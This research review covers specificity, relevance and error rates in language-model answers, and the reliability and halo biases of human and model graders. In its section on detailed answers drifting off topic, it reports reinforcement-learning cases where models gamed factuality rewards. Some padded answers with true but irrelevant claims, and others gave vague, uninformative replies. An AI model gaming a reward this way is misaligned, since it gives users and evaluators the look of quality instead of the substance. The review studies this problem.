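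Pardawala and colleagues describe the six features as independent because no two had a correlation above 0.39. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when 90% of answers have the same relevance rating, there is little variation for any other rating to correlate with. The overlap between the two groups is more convincing because it doesn't rely on a correlation.

Executives have commercial and legal reasons to be vague that language models don't have. The ratings show that an answer can easily be relevant and vague, but not how often a model's answers are both.

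### How a vague answer stays on the question

Chatbots built in the 2010s had an extreme version of this problem. They learned from large collections of conversations and often answered "I don't know". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) traces this to the training objective, which favoured the most probable reply to a message. Generic replies are common in conversation and fit almost any question, while each informative reply is rare.

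The remedy it describes is based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. In its simplest form, the score compares how probable a reply is after a particular question with how probable it is in general:

Score = log [P(reply given the question) ÷ P(reply)]

Suppose "I don't know" makes up 2% of replies to questions about hurricanes and 2% of all replies, while advice to test the generators makes up 0.1% of replies to questions about hurricanes and 0.001% of all replies. A system that picks the most probable reply to a question about hurricanes will choose "I don't know". The new score is the logarithm of the first percentage divided by the second. For "I don't know", the ratio is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so the score is zero. For the advice about generators, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100, so it scores higher.

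By Bayes' rule, the same ratio equals P(question given the reply) ÷ P(question), which measures how much easier it is to guess the question after seeing the reply. Ragas and SCORE use the same idea when they reconstruct the question from the answer, so their relevance scores should penalise a reply that would fit any question. The vague answers that still score well are those that restate the question. Their high relevance scores are correct, because these answers are about what the question asks.

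*Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) trained two chatbots on film and television subtitles, one after removing the replies that a program rated as least specific and the other after removing the same number of short replies. The two chatbots' responses had the same average length, but the one trained without the vague replies gave better and more informative responses, so vagueness wasn't only a matter of length.

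*What makes a good conversation?* (2019) gave a chatbot separate controls for specificity and for how closely a reply related to the previous message, and tried each at several strengths. Researchers were therefore treating the two as different properties well before current models, though having separate controls doesn't prove that the properties are independent.

Some researchers in this field wanted to keep some generic replies. *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation* (2017) points out that people say things like "I don't know what you are talking about" for good reasons, such as to show that they haven't understood. The paper aimed for a system that could respond at different levels of specificity.

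Training can push current models towards vagueness, though they seldom answer everything with "I don't know". *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewarded a model for avoiding factual errors, and the model often learned to give very brief or uninformative answers. The researchers then added a reward for answers that a model grader preferred to the original model's for their density of information. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the grader still preferred the shorter ones. Rewarding the number of claims directly made answers longer but somewhat less accurate.

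### How a detailed answer drifts away from it

Retrieved documents can lead an answer off topic. SCORE includes a question about ice storms and coastal protection in Richland, South Carolina. The answer acknowledges that Richland isn't traditionally a cold region, then discusses ice jams and cites research on the Midwest. These details make the answer more specific, and some of them come from the retrieved literature, but they have little to do with protecting a coast.

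*Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) found a similar trade-off in conversation systems that answer from evidence. When the system saw less of the evidence, its replies fitted the conversation better but the evidence supported them less well. When it saw less of the conversation, the reverse happened. The paper uses "specificity" to mean fit with the conversation, and explicitly not concreteness, so in this report's terms the trade-off is closer to one between relevance and support from the evidence.

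Training can also directly reward answers that drift off topic. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to get higher rewards. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, a model could score highly for factuality and detail by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in response to every question.

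Padding works because the reward's main term divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims. An answer with ten claims, six of them supported, scores 6 ÷ 11 = 0.55. If the model adds ten safe, true statements about a neighbouring subject, the answer scores 16 ÷ 21 = 0.76. Adding one to the denominator avoids division by zero but also favours long answers. A single true claim scores 0.5, while fifty score 0.98.

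Chen and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with different combinations of rewards. Two of the rewards were bonuses, one for making more supported claims and one for giving an answer that a model grader preferred to the original model's. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often each version beat the original model in comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

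| Rewards used in training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a heavy weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When rewarded for precision and detail, the model made 63% more supported claims than the original but lost nearly two comparisons in three. The win rate measures the judge's overall preference rather than relevance, but Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had raised its scores by adding general, correct statements that were less pertinent to the question. These claims made the answers longer without necessarily making them more specific, so counting true claims is a poor measure of specificity. Adding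 the preference reward to the precision reward alone raised the win rate above 50%, but weighting detail heavily lowered it again.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with this method and found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. Their run used only a tenth of the published training steps and raised precision on biographies by about one percentage point, so it can't confirm the size of the effects in the table. They also compared five ways of training models to be more factual. When they filtered out claims that were irrelevant to the prompt, factual precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers, so true but irrelevant claims had been raising the scores.

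## Why do more detailed answers tend to contain more errors?

Padding an answer with safe facts about a related subject can raise its factual precision, but adding detail about the subject itself usually adds errors. A model can add such detail by making an existing claim more specific, such as replacing "in June" with "on 1 June", or by making more claims, such as following the advice about generators with advice about pumps.

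### Finer claims

The conjunction rule of probability explains why a finer claim is riskier. The chance that two statements are both true can never be higher than the chance that either one is true on its own:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

"The season opens on 1 June" is true only if both the month and the day are right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting the month right and, when it does, an 80% chance of getting the day right too. The full date then has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of being right. Adding the day can never make the answer more likely to be true. It lowers the chance very little if the model knows the date, and a lot if the model is guessing.

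A specific claim can't be more probable than a coarser version of itself, but it can easily be more probable than a vague claim about something else. A model may assign a higher probability to the claim that Hurricane Andrew struck on 24 August 1992 than to the claim that utilities usually test their generators every year. Detail is risky mainly when it goes beyond what the model has learned, and tests with a question set called GRANOLA suggest that this happens often.

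### More claims

Each new claim is another chance to be wrong. If every claim has the same chance *e* of being false, and errors are independent of one another, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The table shows the result when 2% of claims are false.

| Claims in the answer | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one error | Expected factual precision |
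|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 98% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 55% | 98% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 87% | 98% |

The model is equally reliable in every row, so factual precision stays the same. The response-level error rate, the share of answers with at least one factual error, still rises steeply. Whether longer answers count as "less accurate" can therefore depend entirely on which measure a study reports. The AI news site Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2, 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. If errors were independent, answers of seven or eight claims would produce about that gap.

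*Lost in Stories* (2026) found a similar pattern in fiction. The number of consistency errors in a generated story, such as a detail that contradicts an earlier one, grew roughly in proportion to the story's length. It is slightly surprising that the error rate per page hardly changed, since later sentences have more earlier text to contradict.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that, on a class of instructions that small slips can break, models' pass rate was 8.5 percentage points lower when they reasoned before answering. Length also explains much of this gap, which shrank to about 2 points when the researchers compared only answers of similar length.

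Real errors are not independent, though. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on questions about sets of documents and found that errors cluster. A Gemini response with any error contained four on average, compared with three for Google's NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. A 40-claim answer with a 2% error rate has 0.8 errors on average. If every faulty answer contained four errors, only 20% of answers would be faulty, rather than the 55% expected if errors were independent. When errors cluster, fewer long answers contain an error than the formula predicts, but those that do contain more errors.

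Faulty answers tend to be longer, as the arithmetic suggests. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and found that answers with invented content were longer on average for every model. A randomly chosen faulty answer was longer than a randomly chosen clean one about 78% of the time. For narrow, targeted questions the figure was 45%, no better than chance, because all the answers were short. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that false answers tend to be longer and vary more in length.

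These correlations can't show that length causes errors. An open-ended question invites a long answer and may also be harder, and a model that doesn't know the answer may ramble. A better test is to ask the same question several times and change only the requested length.

### Does the error rate itself rise with length?

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. A program split each answer into atomic claims and compared each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support the claim, the program checked the results of one Google search. A claim that failed both checks counted as an error. On a sample of 786 claims, the program's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators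 89% of the time.

Factual precision fell as the answers got longer. For biographies it fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, and for the other subjects from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. Precision may have been lower for biographies because their subjects are less well known. *IUQ* (2026) found that models were often less faithful on the same kind of biography than on a related set of general topics, and suggests this is because many of the people are lesser known.

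The average accuracy of a whole answer doesn't show how reliable the added text is. Suppose a biography makes 12 claims per 100 words, and the 500-word version contains everything in the 100-word version.

| Text | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-word biography | 12 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 94.5% |
| 500-word biography | 60 | 54.3 | 5.7 | 90.5% |
| The extra 400 words | 48 | 43.0 | 5.0 | 89.5% |

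Still, about 89.5% of the added claims are correct, regardless of how many claims per 100 words one assumes. The same calculation gives 96.6% for the other subjects. Someone who wants to know more about a person gets 43 more supported claims and five more errors, which is worthwhile for casual reading but not if any single error could do harm.

The table also shows that about half of the increase in errors comes from the longer biography making more claims, and the rest from its claims being less reliable. If the error rate had stayed at 5.5%, the 60 claims would have included 3.3 errors, 2.6 more than in the shorter biography. The higher error rate adds another 2.4.

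Most of the loss in reliability comes early in a biography. By the same method, the second hundred words are about 90% correct and the next three hundred about 89%. Similarly, in another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, factual precision was 97% for the first sentence of a biography, 92% for the second, and 91% for all sentences after the first. GPT-4o seems to start with a few facts it is very likely to get right, such as a person's profession, and then continue with lower but fairly steady accuracy.

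These estimates assume that a long answer contains everything in the short one, which isn't always true. The 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives February 2010 as the date he became Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh. The 200-word version replaces that date with 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as an error.

The checking program may also exaggerate the decline. Long answers include more obscure details, which are more likely to be missing from both Wikipedia and the top search results even when they are true. The program would count these true details as errors. Its verdicts differed from the annotators' on 11% of claims, more than the share of claims it marked as errors in the biographies. The decline is real if the program's mistakes are equally common at every length, but nobody has shown this.

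### Three explanations for the decline

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. Early errors might lead to later ones. A model might become less accurate because it has more text to process. Or it might run out of facts it can recall reliably and turn to ones it recalls less reliably, which they call "facts exhaustion".

#### Early errors leading to later ones

Zhao and colleagues looked for a chain of errors by marking each claim in an answer as 0 if supported and 1 if not. They then calculated the correlation between each mark and the next one, the one after that, and so on. A correlation of 0 would mean that an error doesn't help predict whether later claims are wrong. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances. GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same result, and Llama-3.1-8B gave 0.18 for neighbouring claims.

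A correlation of 0.1 matters because errors are rare. If 9.5% of claims are wrong overall, a claim has roughly a 19% chance of being wrong when it follows an error and a 9% chance otherwise. However, the effect disappears almost immediately, and some of it may come from counting one mistake twice rather than from one error leading to another. If a model invents a prize and writes "She won the prize in 1990", a program may split that sentence into two false claims.

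This method measures each claim against the average for its own answer, so it would mostly miss an early error that made everything after it slightly worse. Such an error would lower the whole answer's average and hardly show up in the correlations.

A second test avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each biography, altered its facts and had GPT-4o continue the text. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The table shows the factual precision of the continuations.

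| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false openings made almost no difference to the rest of the biography. But a wrong birth date is unlikely to lead to other errors, since little else in an actor's life depends on it. An opening that gave Ford the wrong profession would be a harder test.

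Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six tasks that have exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices or predicting a program's output. A computer can check every item in these answers without a human or model grader. The models were more accurate early in an answer than later. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right.

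Difficult problems could produce this pattern by causing both early and late errors, so Amit and colleagues also tested the effect of early errors directly. In one task, a model converts a DNA sequence into its complement by swapping A with T and C with G. The researchers corrupted correct letters or repaired wrong ones in what the model had already written, then had it write a later letter again. Corrupting letters reduced accuracy, and repairing them raised it by a smaller amount. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far affected accuracy about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Accuracy also fell with length alone, but 95% of that drop had occurred by about the 67th letter.

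The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. A single rule produces every letter of the DNA answer, so a run of wrong letters may lead a model to continue the wrong pattern. Most facts in a biography don't follow from one another. Amit and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier text was wrong, while Zhao and colleagues altered one sentence. A long answer about hurricane planning may fall between these two tasks. A wrong opening date for the season would make every deadline calculated from it wrong, but wouldn't affect the advice to fill the fuel tanks.

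#### More text to keep track of

To test the effect of text length alone, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write two sections about the same person. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied in length, and the second was always a 200-word account of their career. They measured factual precision only in the career section, and it changed little as the first section got longer. It fell from 92.50% after a short section on early life to 92.26% after one of about 400 words, and rose from 92.49% to 92.79% when the first section was about personal life.

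A few hundred words is very little text for a modern model, so this result shouldn't be extended to long documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gave models documents of 32,000 tokens or more and asked trap questions that could lead them to invent an answer. Even at 32,000 tokens, only 7 of 35 models invented answers less than 10% of the time, and most models did so more often as the documents got longer. The two tests differ in more than length, because the researchers supplied these documents, whereas GPT-4o wrote its own earlier text.

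#### Running out of well-known facts

The third test compared depth with breadth. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words about one part of a person's life or 200 words about each of two parts. Zhao and colleagues combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same subjects with the same number of words.

| Subjects | 400 words on each | 200 words on each, in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
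| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

Zhao and colleagues found that factual precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher across all the pairs of subjects they tried when GPT-4o could move on to a second subject. They conclude that exhaustion is the main cause of the decline. The evidence fits this explanation but is indirect, because they couldn't examine GPT-4o's internals to see which facts it had learned well.

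In their data, 500-word biographies that could cover any aspect of a person's life were also more accurate (90.5% correct) than 400-word accounts limited to early life or personal life (82.5%). The longer texts were more accurate because GPT-4o could choose what to write about. A question about a particular detail removes this choice, so a short answer to a narrow question can be less accurate than a long answer to a broad one.

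Exhaustion can't explain everything, though. Accuracy fell even in Amit and colleagues' tasks, where the correct answer fixes every item in advance, so a model can't start with the easy parts and leave the doubtful ones for later.

### When a shorter answer is less accurate

Asking a model for shorter answers can increase errors, even if longer answers tend to contain more of them. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models with and without an instruction to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words". The instruction made 11 of the 17 significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The researchers work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, and Google DeepMind is a research and funding partner of the project.

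The questions came from satirical articles and similar material in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a French party, won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model replied with a detailed story about Italian police. An answer passed if a majority of three model graders judged that it did not present the satirical claim as true.

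Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the result to the space a rebuttal needs, since a model has to identify the false assumption, explain the error and supply accurate information. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because "No such plan exists" is only four words and would have passed. A model may instead treat "answer in a few words" as a request for the name of a country. Comparing a plain instruction to be brief with one that adds "and point out any false assumption" would help distinguish the two explanations.

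GPT-4o was among the 11 models that did worse, although its shorter answers were more accurate in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. These results are compatible because extra words in a biography add facts, each of which may be wrong, while extra words in a reply to a misleading question can correct the question. Suppose an engineer asks what to test before the hurricane season opens on 1 September. The reply "the backup generators" contains no false claim, but it doesn't correct the date, so the engineer may test them dangerously late.

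Le Jeune and colleagues tested only models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, added newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that reasoning models were no better than others at resisting subtle false premises. The update doesn't repeat the comparison between brief and ordinary instructions, so the size of the brevity effect in newer models is unknown.

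Longer text, even pure description, doesn't always contain more errors. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study of image-description models by Zhou and colleagues, in which longer descriptions did not lead to more invented content. *HalluCXR* found the opposite for chest X-rays, so the kind of image or question may matter.

### Why the link differs between models

Asking one model for more detail is different from comparing models whose answers differ in length. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, and attributes this to stronger models also happening to write more. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of only about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Much of the extra length was headings, background and explanations of undisputed points, which add few claims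 that are likely to be wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing available. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
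| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The newer reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, made nearly as many correct claims per answer as its predecessor, o3, with far fewer errors. From these figures, o3 made about 1.1 incorrect claims per answer and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3. Answers with similar amounts of detail can therefore contain different numbers of errors. The comparison between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o is less clear because gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims, so part of its improvement may come from saying less.

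A model grader with web access checked the claims, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of those they assessed. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. The exact percentages are still uncertain, but grader error is unlikely to explain the gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 unless the grader treated the two models very differently.

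Other results in the system card suggest where the improvement came from. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking without web access was right 55% of the time and o3 54%. On open-ended prompts, also without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. It apparently had little more factual knowledge than o3 on the short questions, yet was far more accurate when the prompt left open which facts to include. This fits the exhaustion explanation, in which a model can avoid many errors by stopping before it reaches the facts it is less likely to get right.

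Training can also reduce errors by cutting detail. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a version of Mistral, a small open model, originally made 63 claims per biography, of which 30% were supported. After training on claims from its own output that it seemed to "believe", it made about 10, of which 77% were supported. The number of supported claims per biography therefore fell from roughly 19 to 8. Training on a random selection of its claims raised the supported share to 53%, so shorter answers, together with more refusals, account for a good part of the gain. The researchers had noticed in early experiments that length affected factuality, so they gave the main training methods the same number of claims.

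More claims can also bring very little extra information. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measured the factual precision and coverage of answers from six models. On one set of general questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini covered 44% of the reference facts and GPT-4o-mini 43%, but the retrieved documents supported only 29% of Gemini's claims, compared with 39% of GPT-4o-mini's. Jafari and colleagues saw this trade-off between precision and coverage only in Gemini's very long answers. The precision figures are low partly because a true claim counts as unsupported if the documents don't mention it.

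Some models can expand a text without inventing much. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models rewrite doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic tone. All of them added facts to replies shorter than 200 characters. Mistral's factual precision was 0.65 on these short replies and 0.88 on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length, even though its rewrites of the short replies contained about 45% more facts than the originals.

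## Can human and model graders judge the two separately?

To judge specificity and relevance separately, a grader has to apply each criterion consistently and keep one score from influencing the other. A halo effect occurs when an overall impression, or the score on one criterion, influences the other scores. Studies have directly measured how consistently graders judge specificity and relevance, but most tests for halo effects use other criteria, such as grammar and truthfulness.

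### How well people agree

Shomee and colleagues recruited ten people to grade 50 of the hazard answers, with two people grading each answer. The graders labelled the hazard, location, timeline and intensity "yes", "no" or "n/a", and rated relevance from 1 to 10.

| Detail | Same label | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 76% | 0.67 |
| Location | 86% | 56% | 0.68 |
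| Intensity | 78% | 59% | 0.46 |
| Timeline | 52% | 35% | 0.26 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance. It divides the agreement above the chance level by the maximum possible agreement above that level, so kappa for location is (0.86 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 0.68. The chance column follows from the other two. After this correction, people agreed about location as well as they did about hazard. Raw agreement about hazard is higher mainly because most answers got the same hazard label.

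Raw agreement can be far more misleading than this. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six model graders judge whether answers to requests for advice were refusals, then judge translations of the same answers. One grader, Gemma-3-27B, gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was zero. Almost none of the answers were refusals, so a grader that always answered "no" would have done just as well.

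The two people's relevance ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.22. With 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.47, so the true correlation could be close to zero or moderate. Some of the disagreement may come from how people used the scale. The correlation pools ratings from at least five pairs of people, and mixing strict and lenient raters can lower it even if they would all rank the answers in the same order.

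The automatic relevance scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.33 with GPT-4o as the grader and 0.32 with Qwen3-8B. Shomee and colleagues call the scores reasonable proxies for human judgement because these figures exceed 0.22, the correlation between two people's ratings. That is a weak test, but the argument has some merit. If the two people's errors are independent, even a perfect measure of what their ratings have in common would correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.22, or about 0.47. The automatic scores reached about 70% of that maximum, though 50 answers are too few to be confident of this.

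#### The "30–50 years" answer

Agreement on timelines was low partly because a single label covers both whether an answer gives a time and whether the sources support it. In the "next 30–50 years" case, people marked "yes", GPT-4o "n/a" and Qwen "no". Qwen was right, because under the written instructions for both people and models, a timeline that the sources don't support should be marked "no". GPT-4o was wrong to treat the phrase as no timeline, since the instructions for people listed "5-10 years" as an example of one and the models' prompt mentions a "range of years". The people gave credit just for the presence of a time. Their screen also showed the invented user's profile, which contained the same range, and this may have made it look confirmed.

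In the hazard labels, judgments of relevance affected judgments of specificity. When an answer discussed several hazards, some people labelled only the one the question asked about, while others accepted any hazard in the answer. People also had to give the whole answer one label, even if the sources supported only some of its hazards, whereas the model graders labelled each claim separately.

#### Can people keep criteria apart?

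People can give the same answer very different scores for relevance and specificity, as the many relevant but vague replies in the earnings-call ratings show. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2% of pairs, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. There was little room for such splits because people rated the two answers equal on safety in 94.6% of pairs and on truthfulness in 72.4%.

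Clear definitions help people judge criteria separately a good deal. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered one quality of a text at a time and asked 40 annotators whether the change affected each of 11 criteria. The annotators' pooled verdicts matched what the researchers expected 94.4% of the time when they had detailed definitions, and 76.8% of the time when they had only the name of the criterion, such as "fluency". The task was easier than ordinary grading because annotators saw the original and altered texts side by side and only had to say which was better.

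### Changing one quality at a time

Hu and colleagues used the same altered texts to test model graders. They took 1,000 short texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and made 18 versions of each. In one version, they replaced words with more general ones, so "tablet" became "device", "Samsung" became "Korean-brand" and "call" became "contact". A model then scored each text from 1 to 5 on one criterion per prompt. If the model judged the criteria separately, changing one quality would not affect the scores for unrelated ones.

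The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell. Informativeness here means how much of the required source information the text contains, so it is closer to coverage than to specificity.

| Change to the text | Fluency | Grammar | Informativeness | No contradiction of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general words | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 1.18 |
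| Facts contradicted | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Words misspelled | 3.27 | 3.65 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

Making the words more general was meant to lower the informativeness scores GPT-3.5 gave, but it lowered the fluency scores more. Some of the drop in fluency may be fair, because "he can get a Korean-brand device cheaper" is an awkward phrase. But informativeness fell so little that GPT-3.5's scores barely reflected the loss of detail, which a specificity score is supposed to measure.

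False statements had a much larger effect on unrelated scores. Contradicting the facts of a text lowered its grammar score by 2.78 points out of a possible 4, even though the grammar was still correct. If a grader treats specificity the same way, it will rate the September answer less specific than the June answer because its date is wrong.

GPT-4 detected the intended changes better, but grammatical and factual errors affected its scores on unrelated criteria even more. Prometheus, a small model trained for grading, barely distinguished between the criteria. The pattern persisted when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, which suggests that the models applied a default standard of quality regardless of the prompt. All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on current ones.

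Current graders may also find specificity easier to judge than relevance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that when graders assessed translations of the same advice, they were most consistent on criteria tied to explicit cues in the text, such as whether an answer includes a warning, and least reliable on cultural sensitivity. Specific details such as dates and place names are explicit cues, but judging relevance requires interpreting what the person wanted to know.

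### Measuring halo

A high correlation between two scores isn't enough to show a halo effect, because the qualities themselves often go together. A student who writes grammatically probably also argues well, and a fair grader would give high marks for both. Similarly, a model that knows a lot about Miami's water system may give answers that are more detailed and more relevant.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to remove this real correlation. Twelve model graders scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, three times each. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's strictness and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score.

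Suppose the prediction is 120 points for grammar and 120 for argument, and a grader gives 160 for each, so both residuals are +40. If a grader's residuals tend to rise and fall together, something beyond the essay's general quality is affecting the scores. The average correlation between residuals, or "residual halo", was 0.264 across the twelve graders, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The raw correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79.

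Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The planned comparison was with trained people who had graded different essays, in English and on different criteria. Their average residual halo was 0.148, so the models appeared to have more. But a later check, in which eleven of the models graded the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, reversed the result:

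| Essay set | Two human raters | Median model grader | Range of model graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 |
| Set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 |

The later check is fairer because everyone graded the same essays, but it probably overstates the human raters' halo. Eleven of the thirteen graders in the joint analysis were models, so the predictions mostly reflected the models' scores. A person who scored an essay higher overall than the models did would have positive residuals on every criterion, which the method would count as halo. When Sunkavalli analysed the human raters on their own, their residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models or people have more halo.

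Model graders also differ in strictness. Their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, though their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. If one model grades specificity and another grades relevance, a gap between the two scores may only show that one grader is stricter, so the same model and version should grade both.

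### Credit for detail and length

Detail is a reasonable clue that a person knows the subject, since most people find it hard to invent consistent details on the spot. It is a much weaker clue with a language model, which can produce a false date as easily as a true one. A grader who relies on this clue will treat specific answers as correct because they are specific.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found this tendency, which it calls informativeness bias, in models that compare answers about images. It tested the bias by changing how often the more informative answer was the worse one. In the original data, the more informative answer was worse in 32% of pairs, and graders chose the better answer more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance. These results are close to those of a grader that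 ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer, which would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data.

Graders with a source text to check don't necessarily reward added detail. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 add plausible but unsupported details to a summary, such as that a call would take place "around 6 PM". GPT-3.5's scores for informativeness then fell slightly. GPT-4, acting as the grader, lowered its overall score by 1.22 points for the unsupported details and by 0.88 for more general words. A grader that has no source, or doesn't check it carefully, may well penalize vagueness more than invented details.

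Preference for length is harder to measure, because a longer answer may be better. Mikhailov and colleagues compared model graders with people who had judged the same pairs of answers. Ten of the twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the longer answer more often than people did. The longer answers may also have contained more detail, so the result doesn't show whether the models preferred the length itself or the added information. A test that varied length while keeping the facts constant would distinguish these explanations.

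Graders don't always prefer longer answers. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of models trained for the task, but didn't score higher for the extra length. Extra text may sway graders less on polymer design questions than on open-ended ones.

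Length can also make graders less accurate without biasing them toward long answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the outputs in six datasets into four groups by length and compared the accuracy of four strong graders across the groups. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer in three datasets, but in another some graders did better on longer outputs. An adjustment for length that works on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

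### One criterion per call, or the whole rubric at once?

The most common remedy for halo is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the grader never sees its other scores. When Sunkavalli tested this on six of the cheaper models, median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Separate calls don't remove the problem entirely, since Hu and colleagues' graders saw one criterion per prompt and still confused the criteria.

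Grading several criteria together also changes some verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared separate and joint grading by the same models. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict under both methods on 89% of criteria, but all of its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower because a single changed verdict is enough to prevent a full match. If each of nine criteria independently had an 89% chance of matching, all nine would match about 35% of the time.

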